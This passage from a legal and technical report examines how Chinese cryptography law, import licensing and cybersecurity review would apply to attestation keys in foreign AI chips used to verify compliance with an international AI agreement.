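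Some Chinese engineers have tried combining the two countries' algorithms. *Hybrid Post-quantum Key Exchange SM2-MLKEM for TLSv1.3* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting up connections with both SM2's curve and ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on a key. Each contributes half of a 64-byte shared secret, so an attacker would have to break both to recover all of it. This IETF draft records an official code for the combination, but it expired in May 2026 without becoming a standard. It covers only key exchange, so it would protect the connection to an attesting machine but leave the report's signature exposed to a quantum computer.

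If China adopts a different post-quantum signature algorithm from the United States, the present divide will continue, with larger keys and less familiar mathematics. During the transition, a chip sold in both markets might have to support four signature algorithms: ECDSA, SM2 and a post-quantum replacement for each. Manufacturers would also have to decide which of these to build into permanent start-up code before China had chosen its new algorithm.

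#### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods.

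People outside the group that knows the details therefore cannot tell whether ECDSA or SM2 is affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the statement leaves this open for elliptic curves, on which Bitcoin's signatures also depend. A general method for computing d from Q would weaken both algorithms, and SM2 would have less margin than P-384. A flaw in the constants of particular American curves might not affect SM2, nor might one confined to ECDSA's signing equation, which SM2 does not use.

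The statement also does not cover the post-quantum algorithms China is considering. New designs can fail under this kind of scrutiny. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used.

Secrecy makes it harder to agree on an algorithm. The two companies reported the details to the United States government, and China presumably does not have them. Chinese experts asked to approve ECDSA now would have to consider that the United States might know of a flaw in it. An inspectorate asked to rely on SM2 would also have reason to wait, because a flaw in ECDSA might also affect SM2.

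## Keys and certificates held by a foreign manufacturer

If AMD replaced ECDSA with SM2 in its server chips, it would still decide which chips counted as genuine. The algorithm doesn't determine who knows the private key or who certifies the public key. A manufacturer could therefore forge an attestation report under either algorithm by signing it with a copy of a chip's private key, or by creating a new key pair on an ordinary computer and certifying it as belonging to a chip.

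Article 39 of the 2023 Regulations lists key management mechanisms (密钥管理机制) separately from algorithms and protocols among the techniques that need technical review in CII. The Regulations do not define the term. In ordinary technical usage, it covers how an organisation creates, distributes, stores, replaces and destroys its keys.

### The life of an attestation key

#### Creation and certification

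The manufacturer has the most power over a chip's keys when the chip is made. NVIDIA fuses a key into each Blackwell GPU, and anyone who controlled the equipment at that moment could in principle copy it. AMD's chips seem to derive their keys from a permanent secret, but customers can download certificates for firmware versions that AMD has not yet released. AMD must therefore be able to work out the public key that a chip will derive in the future, and the simplest way is to keep a secret from which it could also compute the private key. Intel permanently stores the root keys of some multi-processor servers.

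This is not evidence that any of the three companies has forged a report. But a Chinese regulator could not tell from examining the chip whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of the key, because any copy would be in the manufacturer's systems, probably in another country. A technical review of the mechanism would have to cover those systems or rely on the manufacturer's account of what they contain.

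The SCA could reject AMD's arrangements, but it probably could not demand the keys, even as a condition of approval. Article 47 of the Regulations repeats the Law's ban on forcing companies to disclose proprietary information about cryptography, which would presumably include a private root key. The ban also protects the verifier, since a Chinese authority with the root key could certify false chips. A cautious foreign government might still worry that Chinese security agencies would use other powers to obtain the key.

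At the certification stage, the manufacturer can refuse a certificate to any chip. The main rules for this stage are Article 22 of the Regulations, on electronic certification services, and Article 29, on the national source of trust.

#### Storage and use

Article 7 of the 2025 CII Provisions requires a CII operator to appoint a key administrator, a cryptographic operator and a cryptographic security auditor. The first two need a cryptography-related degree or a national vocational certificate in cryptography, and the auditor needs professional skill in security auditing. The CII operator must also run background checks on its cryptography staff and train them regularly.

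A facility's key administrator can record which chip has which certificate, but cannot read, replace or destroy a fused attestation key. This lack of control does not clearly breach Article 7, which regulates the operator's staff and does not list the keys they must control. The article also does not cover the manufacturer's employees who guard the root key, although they have far more power over the facility's attestation than its administrator does.

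The penalties suggest that the technical review required by Article 9 of the Provisions is a greater obstacle than the staffing requirement. An operator that fails to appoint the required staff is ordered to correct the failure but is not fined. An operator that refuses to correct an unreviewed key management mechanism faces the Provisions' fine on operators, and the manager directly responsible faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

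The manufacturer is not involved in individual signatures, but it signs the firmware that determines what the chip reports. A malicious firmware update could make a chip sign a false measurement with a genuine key. This possibility is similar to the Chinese suspicion that foreign chips allow remote control.

#### Renewal and revocation

An AMD chip's attestation key changes with its firmware, so each firmware update needs a new certificate. AMD can stop the chip from attesting by withholding that certificate, unless the operator has downloaded it in advance. AMD can also revoke certificates it has already issued.

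A licensed Chinese certificate authority would have less freedom. In 2024 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses these authorities, published draft measures that list when they may revoke a certificate:

- the holder asks for revocation
- the holder gave false information
- the holder broke the service agreement
- the certificate's security is no longer assured
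- another law or regulation provides for it.

Under the draft, an authority that planned to stop its service would have to notify those affected 90 days in advance and negotiate a handover with another authority. If it found no successor, the ministry would appoint one. An American chip maker with no Chinese licence has no such duties to a Chinese data centre unless its contracts impose them.

### Is a chip maker an electronic certification service?

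Under Article 22, anyone who uses commercial cryptography to provide electronic certification services (电子认证服务) needs suitable premises, equipment and staff, and the SCA's consent. The SCA has recently replaced its detailed rules. According to USITO's *SCA Released Administrative Measures for the Use of Cryptography in Electronic Certification* (2026), the new measures are dated 3 June 2026 and take effect on 1 July.

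The SCA's March 2025 draft of those measures required an applicant to be an enterprise with legal personality and to have a certification system in China that met Chinese cryptographic standards. The permit would last five years. MIIT's separate draft also required at least 60 specialised staff and 70 million yuan of registered capital. If the final SCA measures kept the requirement that the system be in China, AMD could not qualify with a certificate service run from abroad.

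The argument that AMD needs no permit starts from the definition of an electronic signature in the Electronic Signature Law. China Law & Practice's *PRC Electronic Signatures Law* (2004) translates the start of the definition as "data in electronic form contained in or attached to a data message". Under the Chinese text as amended in 2019, the data must identify the signatory and show that the signatory accepts the message's content. An attestation report identifies a chip, and nobody accepts the report's content the way a party accepts a contract.

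Article 13 of the same law supports the same conclusion. According to a November 2026 summary by China.com, a Chinese news portal, the data used to create a reliable signature must belong exclusively to the signatory, and only the signatory may control it at the time of signing. A data centre operator could not meet this test with an attestation key, because attestation works only if the operator cannot sign whatever it likes.

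The certificates that Chinese authorities issue also seem designed for people and organisations. China.com describes a certification practice standard, in force since 18 January 2026, that has high and basic grades of electronic signature certificate for individuals and for institutions, but none for devices. MIIT's 2024 draft would go further and exclude any activity that serves only to identify the holder of a certificate.

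However, Article 22 does not mention electronic signatures, and the Regulations do not define electronic certification, so the SCA could read the term to include every company that issues certificates. MIIT's proposed exclusion only partly supports a chip maker's position, because an attestation certificate identifies a chip and also lets the verifier check a signed report. The exclusion may also never have become law. China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures on Electronic Certification Services (2009)* (2015) lists the 2015 version of MIIT's measures as valid.

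The narrower reading is still more convincing. The SCA's 2024 measures on certification for government business define that service as the certification of electronic signatures. The broad reading would also require a permit for every maker of phones, routers and payment terminals that gives its devices certificates, and the licensing conditions hardly suit such companies. A chip maker that only certifies its own products is therefore probably not providing an electronic certification service. The risk would be greater if it also set up a business in China to verify other companies' attestation reports.

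Article 30 of the Regulations requires an SCA-approved body to provide the certification for electronic signatures, seals and licences used in government activities. The SCA's 2024 measures require that body to have equipment located in China and at least 30 specialised staff. An unapproved provider faces a fine of 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, or up to three times its unlawful income if that income is at least 300,000 yuan.

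If a Chinese ministry submitted attestation reports as its own signed declarations under an AI agreement, Article 30 might apply. The ministry could reduce that risk by signing a covering declaration with its own Chinese certificate and attaching the chip's report as technical evidence.

### Foreign roots under Chinese law

#### The national source of trust

Article 29 of the Regulations puts the SCA in charge of the sources of trust (信任源) and commits the state to a unified trust mechanism for electronic certification. The SCA works with other departments to establish mutual recognition among certification services.

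As worded, Article 29 doesn't require every certificate used in China to lead back to a state root, so a facility that uses AMD's root does not break it. The Regulations attach no penalty to the article. MIIT's draft would require licensed certificate authorities to file their certificate chains with the ministry and join the national trust system, but these duties would not apply to a chip maker outside the licensing rules.

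China's newer technical standards also do not appear to settle who may hold a root. According to Digital Policy Alert, GB/T 19771-2025, in force since 1 February 2026, sets functional requirements and data formats that let the parts of a public key infrastructure work together.

Article 29 may have more influence through technical review. A panel examining a foreign key management mechanism could reasonably ask why a critical facility should depend on a root outside the SCA-managed system. The Regulations do not make such dependence a ground for refusal, but a panel that judges security and suitability can consider it.

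#### Recognition of foreign certificates

Under Article 26 of the Electronic Signature Law, a certificate issued abroad by a foreign certification service has the same legal effect as a Chinese one if MIIT approves it under an agreement or on the basis of reciprocity. The ministry's 2024 draft repeats the rule and adds a procedure. The applicant would identify the foreign service and the type of certificate, describe the technical specifications and intended uses, and submit a recognition plan and a security risk assessment. MIIT would commission an expert review and publish the result.

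In a pilot scheme, Guangdong and Hong Kong recognise each other's certificates without either side certifying the other's root. Under the pilot's recognition measures, each government publishes a list of trusted certificates for its own territory and republishes the other's list. Software in Guangdong can accept a Hong Kong certificate because it is on the list. States could use a similar list for chip makers' roots. However, the pilot covers only electronic transactions between the two territories, which are much less sensitive than the inspection of AI data centres.

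A chip maker would have difficulty using Article 26 while arguing that it needs no permit under Article 22. If its certificates are not electronic signature certificates, neither the licensing rules nor the recognition procedure applies.

Recognition gives a certificate legal effect, for example when a Chinese court has to decide who signed a document. But it does not certify a product or approve a key management mechanism, so a CII operator would still need the SCA's review. A foreign inspectorate can check a signature without Chinese recognition because it can choose its own trusted roots. Recognition would matter mainly if Chinese authorities also had to accept the report, for instance in a dispute over whether a facility had complied.

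### The manufacturer's outside service

Even if China accepted a foreign key inside a chip, it might object to regular contact with the manufacturer's servers. The computer that verifies the chip's reports can avoid much of that contact by using stored certificates and reference measurements, and the parties can choose where to put that computer.

| | Manufacturer's online service | Stored certificates, computer abroad | Stored certificates, computer in the data centre |
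|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer receives | Attestation evidence or chip identities, IP addresses and the time of each check | Only what the download request reveals | Only what the download request reveals |
| What else leaves China | The report or the service's result, sent to the verifier | The full report | The result alone, if the verifier accepts that |
| Revocation information | Current | As old as the last download | As old as the last download |
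| If the manufacturer ends its service | Checks stop | Checks continue for existing firmware until the certificates expire | Checks continue for existing firmware until the certificates expire |

A foreign intelligence agency would value knowing roughly how many GPUs a facility has and which ones run old firmware with known flaws. A single chip identity reveals little, but the online service's records would show both facts if it checked every GPU in the facility every day.

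Using a computer inside the data centre keeps the most information in China, but the verifier would have to protect that computer from tampering in a building controlled by the inspected party. If only a "yes" or "no" left the country, the computer would also have to sign that answer, which would create another key to certify and protect.

#### Data-export rules

Article 10 of the 2025 CII Provisions requires commercial cryptography for sensitive data but does not forbid transfers abroad. The main laws regulating such transfers are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

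An attestation report normally contains no personal information, so the main issue is whether it counts as "important data", broadly meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. A CII operator needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends important data abroad. Under the agency's March 2024 provisions, a company need not submit data for assessment as important data unless the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that the data is important. An operator could therefore start sending reports lawfully and later have to stop because its regulator notified it that they are important data. The authorities would have more reason to issue such a notice for a complete inventory of a facility's chips than for a single report.

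Article 36 of the Data Security Law may be a more direct obstacle, because it forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. An inspectorate that checks compliance with an agreement is not obviously a law enforcement body, though one that can impose penalties might be. The article also lets Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data under treaties or on the basis of reciprocity, so an agreement between states could provide the required approval, which a private contract cannot do.

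#### Sanctions and the end of service

If the United States prohibited a chip maker from serving a Chinese operator, the effects would depend on what the company did. If its online service refused requests from the facility, attestation would stop at once. Revoking the facility's certificates would take effect more slowly, because a verifier with a stored revocation list would keep accepting them until it fetched an updated list.

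If AMD revoked a certificate, a foreign inspectorate might not know whether the key had leaked or a government had ordered the revocation. The usual format for revocation lists has a field for the reason, but issuers may leave it empty. The inspectorate could accept forged reports from a leaked key if it ignored the new list, but following the list would leave it unable to monitor a facility that had done nothing wrong.

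An operator that had stored AMD's seven-year certificates in advance could continue attestation for some time without AMD's servers. But AMD also supplies and signs the firmware. Without new firmware from AMD, the operator would have to either keep running old versions, with any flaws researchers had since found, or replace the chips.

### Three ways to change who controls the key

China could ask for a domestic certificate on the manufacturer's key, a key created by the data centre's owner, or a key to which the manufacturer and owner both contribute. Giving the Chinese owner more control over the secret key makes the arrangement fit Chinese rules more easily, but the verifier then needs other evidence that the owner cannot forge reports.

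#### A Chinese certificate for a foreign key

The manufacturer has already certified that the public key Q belongs to a particular chip. A Chinese certificate authority could sign a second certificate for the same Q, and could use SM2 to do so. Hygon's certificates have room for signatures from both the chip and its owner, so a certificate format can accommodate two issuers.

This would fit the aims of Article 29, and a Chinese verifier could continue to trust the chip after the manufacturer had revoked its own certificate. But the private key d would not change, so a manufacturer that had kept a copy could still sign with it. The key's creation would still need technical review under Article 39, and so would ECDSA if the chip signed with it.

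The Chinese authority would also need evidence that the key was in a genuine chip. It could send the chip a random challenge and check the signed answer, which would show that the device had access to the private key d but not that nobody else had a copy. It could instead rely on the manufacturer's certificate, but it would then depend on the foreign root that the second certificate was supposed to supplement. For electronic signature certificates, according to China.com, the 2026 standard requires an authority to check the applicant's identity itself and forbids it to outsource the check. A regulator that applied the same principle to chips might not accept the manufacturer's assurance.

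A domestic authority can also lose its licence. MIIT cancelled the licences of two certification bodies on 6 November 2026, and a third body's licence had expired in July without an application for renewal. In its explanation of the 2024 draft, the ministry complained that some bodies held licences without operating and that others provided non-compliant services.

Adding a Chinese certificate does not weaken a foreign verifier's checks if the manufacturer's certificate stays in place and the verifier continues to check it. If the Chinese certificate replaced the manufacturer's, an authority in the inspected country could certify a key held on an ordinary computer, and the verifier could not detect the fraud cryptographically.

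#### A key created by the Chinese owner

The owner could instead generate the key d in its own security module and load it into the chip. This arrangement is the easiest to reconcile with Chinese rules because the operator's key administrator could store, replace and destroy the key, the whole mechanism would be in China for the SCA to examine, and a Chinese authority could issue the certificate. The chip would still need to be certified and its algorithm approved.

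The foreign verifier would lose the main benefit of attestation. An owner who creates the private key d outside the chip can keep a copy, run unapproved software and sign a report that describes the approved software, and every signature and certificate would still be valid.

The chip could generate the key internally at the owner's command and never release it. The owner would then decide when to create and destroy the key without ever seeing it. But the verifier would need proof that the chip had done this, and that proof would normally be a signature from a key that the manufacturer had certified, so verification would still depend on a foreign root, one step higher in the chain. AMD's loaded key for cloud providers has a similar limitation because AMD must certify it.

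#### A key created jointly

A joint key avoids giving either side the whole secret. In one possible design, the chip generates a private share d₁ and publishes Q₁ = d₁G, where G is the curve's fixed point. The owner generates d₂ and publishes Q₂ = d₂G. The owner sends d₂ to the chip over an encrypted connection, and the chip computes

d = d₁ + d₂ mod n, with public key Q = Q₁ + Q₂.

The manufacturer certifies the public key Q₁ = d₁G, a Chinese authority certifies Q₂ = d₂G, and the verifier adds the two points to obtain Q = (d₁ + d₂)G. Q is an ordinary public key that works with either ECDSA or SM2.

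The owner could cheat if it saw Q₁ before choosing its own share. It could pick a number x and publish Q₂ = xG − Q₁. Q₁ + Q₂ would then equal xG, and the owner would know the entire private key, x. To prevent this, the verifier must require proof that the owner knows d₂, such as a signature made with it. An owner who had constructed Q₂ from Q₁ in this way would not know d₂, so it could not produce the proof.

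A manufacturer that had kept d₁ could no longer forge a report by itself, and neither could an owner who knew only d₂. But the manufacturer's firmware would handle both shares inside the chip, so a malicious update could reveal the owner's share or the complete key. The owner would have to examine each update or trust the manufacturer.

Under Chinese law, the joint procedure would be a key management mechanism and would need technical review in CII. It would be more likely to pass than a wholly foreign key, because the operator's key administrator would control one share and could replace it. It might also meet the review's innovation condition, because the mechanism is new. The SCA could still object to the foreign share, and manufacturers would have to change their products. For instance, firmware cannot read NVIDIA's fused key, so it could not combine that key with an owner's share.

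The verifier would keep most of its protection against forgery, as long as the owner could not obtain d₁. Attestation would be somewhat less dependable, because either the manufacturer or the Chinese authority could halt it by revoking its certificate. The design would give the verifier little protection if a Chinese company made the chip, because organisations under Chinese jurisdiction would then supply both shares. In that case the inspectorate would have to contribute its own share and satisfy itself that the chip could not leak it.

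## Import licences and national security review

A foreign chip used for attestation in a Chinese data centre may need an import licence. If the data centre is critical information infrastructure (CII), buying the chip may also require a national security review. Replacing ECDSA with SM2 would not remove either requirement.

### When an import needs a licence

Article 28 of the Cryptography Law requires an import licence for commercial cryptography that has an encryption function and concerns national security or the public interest. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), the SCA and the customs administration publish a list of these items. Under Article 32 of the 2023 Regulations, importers need a licence only for listed items, so an unlisted device can be imported without a licence even if it plainly concerns national security.

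Article 28 exempts cryptography in mass consumer products from import licensing. According to the law firm Han Kun, the SCA explained in April 2020 that these are products for personal use that the public can buy freely through ordinary retail channels and whose cryptographic function users cannot easily change. A gaming graphics card might qualify. A data-centre GPU would not, but it would need the exemption only if it were on the import licensing list.

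#### The list in force

The 1999 regulations required importers to get the SCA's approval for cryptographic products and for equipment containing cryptographic technology. Without the core-function test, that wording could have covered a GPU that performs attestation.

A much shorter list replaced this system on 1 January 2021. Inside Privacy's *China Publishes Lists and Rules Related to Import and Export* counts only four types of hardware. The 2025 licensing catalogue sets out the thresholds:

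| Listed product | Function | Minimum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted telephone, fixed or mobile | Encrypts the data it transmits | None |
| Encrypted fax machine | Encrypts the data it transmits | None |
| Cipher machine or cipher card | Mainly performs cryptographic operations | 10 gigabits per second for symmetric encryption and decryption |
| Encryption VPN device | Mainly provides an IPSec or SSL virtual private network | 10 gigabits per second for encrypted communication |

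Each product must also contain an algorithm with a key of at least 64 bits for a symmetric cipher, 768 bits for a method based on factoring, such as RSA, or 128 bits for one based on elliptic curves. Almost all modern cryptography exceeds these minimums.

MOFCOM's *公布2026年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025) announced a new catalogue effective 1 January 2026. China Briefing's *Dual-Use Items and Technology Import/Export License Management Catalogue* (2026) compared the two editions line by line and found about 84 additional items. It reported no change to the cryptography import list, so the same four entries presumably still apply in December 2026.

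#### Servers, accelerators and verification modules

An AI server easily meets the key-length condition, since its chips sign with 256-bit or 384-bit elliptic-curve keys. A GPU is not a cipher machine because its main function is computing, even though in its protected mode it encrypts traffic to and from the central processor, probably at more than 10 gigabits per second. A server's network card should stay off the list for the same reason, even if it can encrypt traffic at high speed.

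A separate verification module is a closer case, because signing reports is a cryptographic operation and might be the module's only function. But the entry for cipher machines also requires fast symmetric encryption, which a device that only signs does not perform.

The export control list published at the same time supports this reading. According to a Japanese translation by the trade-control organisation CISTEC, a cipher machine can qualify for the export list either by encrypting quickly or by making 50,000 signatures per second. The import list has no criterion for signing speed, so even a very fast signing device falls outside it.

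A module with more functions could need a licence. For example, inspectors might want a device that records a data centre's network traffic and encrypts the recording at 10 gigabits per second. If its main function was encryption, it would probably count as a cipher machine. A VPN gateway for attestation reports could stay well below the threshold, because an AMD report is only 1,184 bytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry about a million of them a second, far more than an inspectorate would need.

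The authorities could add GPUs, which encrypt data, to the list if they decided that GPUs concerned national security. It would be harder to add a device that only signs, because Article 28 limits import licensing to cryptography with an encryption function (加密保护功能). To rely on this limit, a designer would have to leave encryption out of the module and let another machine set up any encrypted connection to the verifier.

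#### Applications and customs checks

An importer of a listed item applies to MOFCOM through the provincial commerce department. Article 34 of the Regulations requires

- identity documents for the company's legal representative, its main managers and the person handling the application
- a copy of the contract or agreement
- a technical description of the cryptography
- proof of the end user and end use
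- any other documents MOFCOM specifies.

MOFCOM and the SCA examine the application together and must decide within 45 working days of accepting it. The licence allows the item into China but does not replace product certification or technical review.

Customs can also delay goods that need no licence. Under Article 33, customs must question an importer who presents no licence if it has evidence that the goods may be on the list. It can then ask MOFCOM to determine, with the SCA, whether the list covers them. Customs must not release the goods in the meantime, and Article 33 sets no deadline for the determination. The parties to an AI agreement would do well to obtain written confirmation from MOFCOM before shipping an unfamiliar verification module.

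A product's name and description determine whether the catalogue covers it, and the customs codes are only for reference. An importer still needs a licence to bring a listed device from abroad into a bonded zone, where goods can be stored without paying import duty, because Article 32 covers movements between such zones and foreign countries. The article has no exception for equipment that inspectors bring with them.

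### National security review of purchases

The second paragraph of Article 27 of the Law requires a CII operator to undergo a security review when it buys network products or services that involve commercial cryptography and may affect national security. Article 40 of the Regulations repeats this requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China conducts the review with the SCA and other departments.

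The Cybersecurity Review Measures set out the procedure for national security review. Thirteen authorities issued them in December 2021, and they took effect on 15 February 2022. They cover high-performance computers, servers and cloud services by name, whether or not these involve cryptography. The buyer of an AI server could therefore still face a review even if the manufacturer removed attestation from it.

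#### Who starts a review

The operator must first judge what risks the product could create once in use. If the purchase affects or may affect national security, the operator files for review with the Cyberspace Administration's Cybersecurity Review Office. The filing includes an analysis of the effect on national security, along with the purchase documents or the proposed contract.

The authorities can also start a review themselves. Under Article 16, if any of the thirteen agencies identifies a product or service that may affect national security, the Office can review it after getting approval from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration reviewed products that the American memory-chip maker Micron sold in China. About seven weeks after announcing the review, it told CII operators to stop buying them.

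Article 16 does not mention CII, so the authorities could try to use it against chips in other AI data centres. An operator could argue that Article 2 limits the Measures to purchases by CII operators and data processing by online platforms. But a large cloud company might count as a platform, and few companies would want to contest a decision approved at that level.

On a literal reading, the operator would have no duty to file if an inspectorate lent the facility a verification device without charge, because the duty depends on a purchase. The authorities could still start a review under Article 16, and they would have obvious reasons to do so if the device belonged to a foreign inspectorate.

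#### Risks the reviewers weigh

Article 10 lists the risks. Several correspond closely to features of foreign attestation:

| Risk under Article 10 | How foreign attestation could raise it |
|---|---|
| Someone illegally controls, disrupts or damages the facility | The manufacturer signs the firmware and could misuse an update |
| Supply stops and interrupts the facility's work | The manufacturer withholds firmware or certificates |
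| The product lacks openness, transparency or alternative sources, or politics or trade disputes threaten its supply | Only the manufacturer can certify the chip, and its government may forbid it to do so |
| The supplier breaks Chinese law | The chip contains uncertified products or unreviewed algorithms |
| Important data leaks or leaves China illegally | Reports disclose chip identities and firmware versions |

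Attestation could also count in a product's favour, because an operator can use it to detect altered firmware. The reviewers would have to weigh that benefit against the added dependence on the manufacturer. The applicant would have a stronger case on transparency and continuity of supply if the specification were public and the verifier worked without the manufacturer's servers.

Article 6 requires the operator to have the supplier promise, normally in the contract, not to use its position to obtain user data or control users' equipment illegally. The supplier must also promise not to cut off supplies or necessary technical support without a legitimate reason.

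An American company might find the promise of continued support difficult to keep. If the United States ordered the company to stop issuing certificates to a Chinese facility, the company would have a strong reason under American law, but the Measures do not specify whether Chinese authorities would accept that reason as legitimate. The promise about control would be easier to reconcile with an AI agreement. It covers only illegal control, so a function that Chinese law had authorised under the agreement would not breach it.

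#### Time limits and fines

The Office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, then 30 to complete a preliminary review, which it can extend by 15 in complex cases. The other authorities then have 15 working days to respond to its proposed conclusion. If they agree, the process should finish within 55 working days, or 70 if the preliminary review is extended.

If the agencies taking part disagree, the case goes into a special procedure, which normally takes up to 90 working days and ends with a decision that the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission must approve. The total could reach 160 working days, or more than seven months. The special procedure can run longer in complex cases, and the time applicants take to supply extra material does not count. Foreign attestation would be a likely subject of disagreement because the commerce ministry and the state security ministry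 both take part and could weigh it very differently.

Under Article 37 of the Law, if a CII operator uses a product that has not had the required review or has failed it, the authorities order the operator to stop using the product and fine it one to ten times the purchase price. Managers and other staff directly responsible are fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. Article 61 of the Regulations sets the same penalties.

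An operator that bought 500 million yuan of AI servers without a required review would face a fine of 500 million to 5 billion yuan. By comparison, the maximum fine on an operator for using an unreviewed algorithm is 1 million yuan.

### Remote functions in foreign AI chips

The Measures do not mention attestation, but the authorities might object to remote tracking or shutdown features in a foreign AI chip, since they publicly questioned NVIDIA about both in 2025.

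#### The H20 summons

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 GPU and submit supporting documents. According to the translation in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, the agency noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

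The agency based the summons on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It did not cite the Cryptography Law, so the summons was not a decision on NVIDIA's algorithms or attestation keys. The agency published no technical evidence of a backdoor with its statement.

NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day, Deutsche Welle reported. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., gave a longer answer in early August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company opposed building remote shutdown into hardware, even for governments, because attackers could exploit it. It cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access to users' keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

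NVIDIA accepted optional software for monitoring and diagnostics if the user knew about it and consented. Ordinary attestation fits this position fairly well, since software on the machine requests the report and the chip sends nothing by itself. A chip that stopped working whenever it failed to attest would fit less well. A scheme for Chinese facilities would be easier to defend if a missing report had only diplomatic or legal consequences and the machine kept running.

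The denial does not settle the matter for a regulator, because a company with a hidden remote function in its chips would also deny it. An outside laboratory would have great difficulty proving that a chip with billions of transistors had no such function. The agency does not appear to have published any finding since the summons.

#### American proposals for location verification

The Chinese agency's concern about tracking had a basis in proposed US legislation. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips to detect smuggling, particularly to China.

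One way to verify a chip's location is to time a signed reply. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and returns it. If the reply takes time t, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ ct/2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A server in Singapore that received such a reply would therefore know that the chip was not in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. The method works only if the signing key cannot leave the chip, which is also what attestation requires. A Chinese regulator could thus reasonably worry that a manufacturer might use an attestation key for tracking as well.

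A House committee passed a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require such a mechanism for exported chips.

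Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the options. "Company attestations" presumably means written statements by companies, not reports signed by chips. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

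The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances had improved. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip export bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had already agreed to attach three bills. These probably include the Chip Security Act, which was one of three bills lawmakers were considering in November.

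If the bill passed, the Commerce Department might require an American manufacturer to include a location function in chips sold lawfully to China, and Chinese reviewers could treat that function as a means of illegal control or data collection. Site audits would not require changing the chip, but China would have to admit the auditors.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Attestation in new Chinese facilities would then depend on Chinese chips or on older American chips, which the US government could still allow case by case.

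#### Unpublished guidance against foreign chips

None of the Law, the Regulations or the Measures bans foreign AI chips as such, but journalists have reported official instructions that go further. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was reportedly strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies.

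In November 2025, Reuters reported, also citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and the authorities would decide on projects further along case by case.

Neither instruction appears to have been published, so it is hard to tell how far they still apply in late 2026, how the authorities define state funding or whether a company can appeal. A private operator without state money could argue that a notice discouraging purchases creates no legal duty, but a state enterprise or a company that depends on official approvals would have little reason to test that argument.

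The reported funding rule could matter more to an AI agreement than import licensing, because local governments support many Chinese data centres. If the authorities applied the rule consistently, a foreign verifier would find mostly Chinese chips in these facilities, with attestation keys certified by Chinese root keys.

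## The assessment a facility must pass each year

Technical review and product certification examine a technique or a chip before a facility uses it. The application assessment (密评) examines the facility itself, so the assessor would see a foreign attestation scheme in use. The assessor judges compliance as well as performance, so a foreign scheme could work as designed and still be found noncompliant.

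### From the plan to the running facility

Articles 11 to 13 of the 2025 CII Provisions require an assessment at several points in the life of a critical facility:

| When | What the assessor examines | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The cryptography application plan | The operator may not build from the plan |
| Construction, if the plan changes | The revised plan | The operator may not continue under the revised plan |
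| Before operation | The finished facility | The operator must rework the facility and may not open it in the meantime |
| Operation, at least once a year | The running facility | The operator must rework the facility and keep it secure in the meantime |

An assessor would first see an attestation scheme in the operator's written plan. Under Article 10 of the SCA's assessment Measures, the assessor of a plan checks whether the operator has chosen the right requirements from the standards and justified leaving any out, whether the techniques and products comply, and whether the key management is secure. An operator that learns at this stage that ECDSA is unacceptable loses only what it spent on the plan. Fu, Zhou and Tan therefore advise companies with foreign cryptographic products to talk to a testing body early if necessary.

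In Shanghai, officials would see many such plans themselves. A 2024 guide from the city's cryptography authority covers important networks, including critical information infrastructure (CII) and networks at level three and above. For digital projects costing 30 million yuan or more, which would include almost any AI data centre, the operator must either send the plan's assessment to the authority for a second check or let its officials sit in on the expert review.

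Failing the assessment before operation has the most serious consequence. The operator has already bought and installed the chips, which must sit idle until the facility passes. The same defect found a year later would not stop the facility from running.

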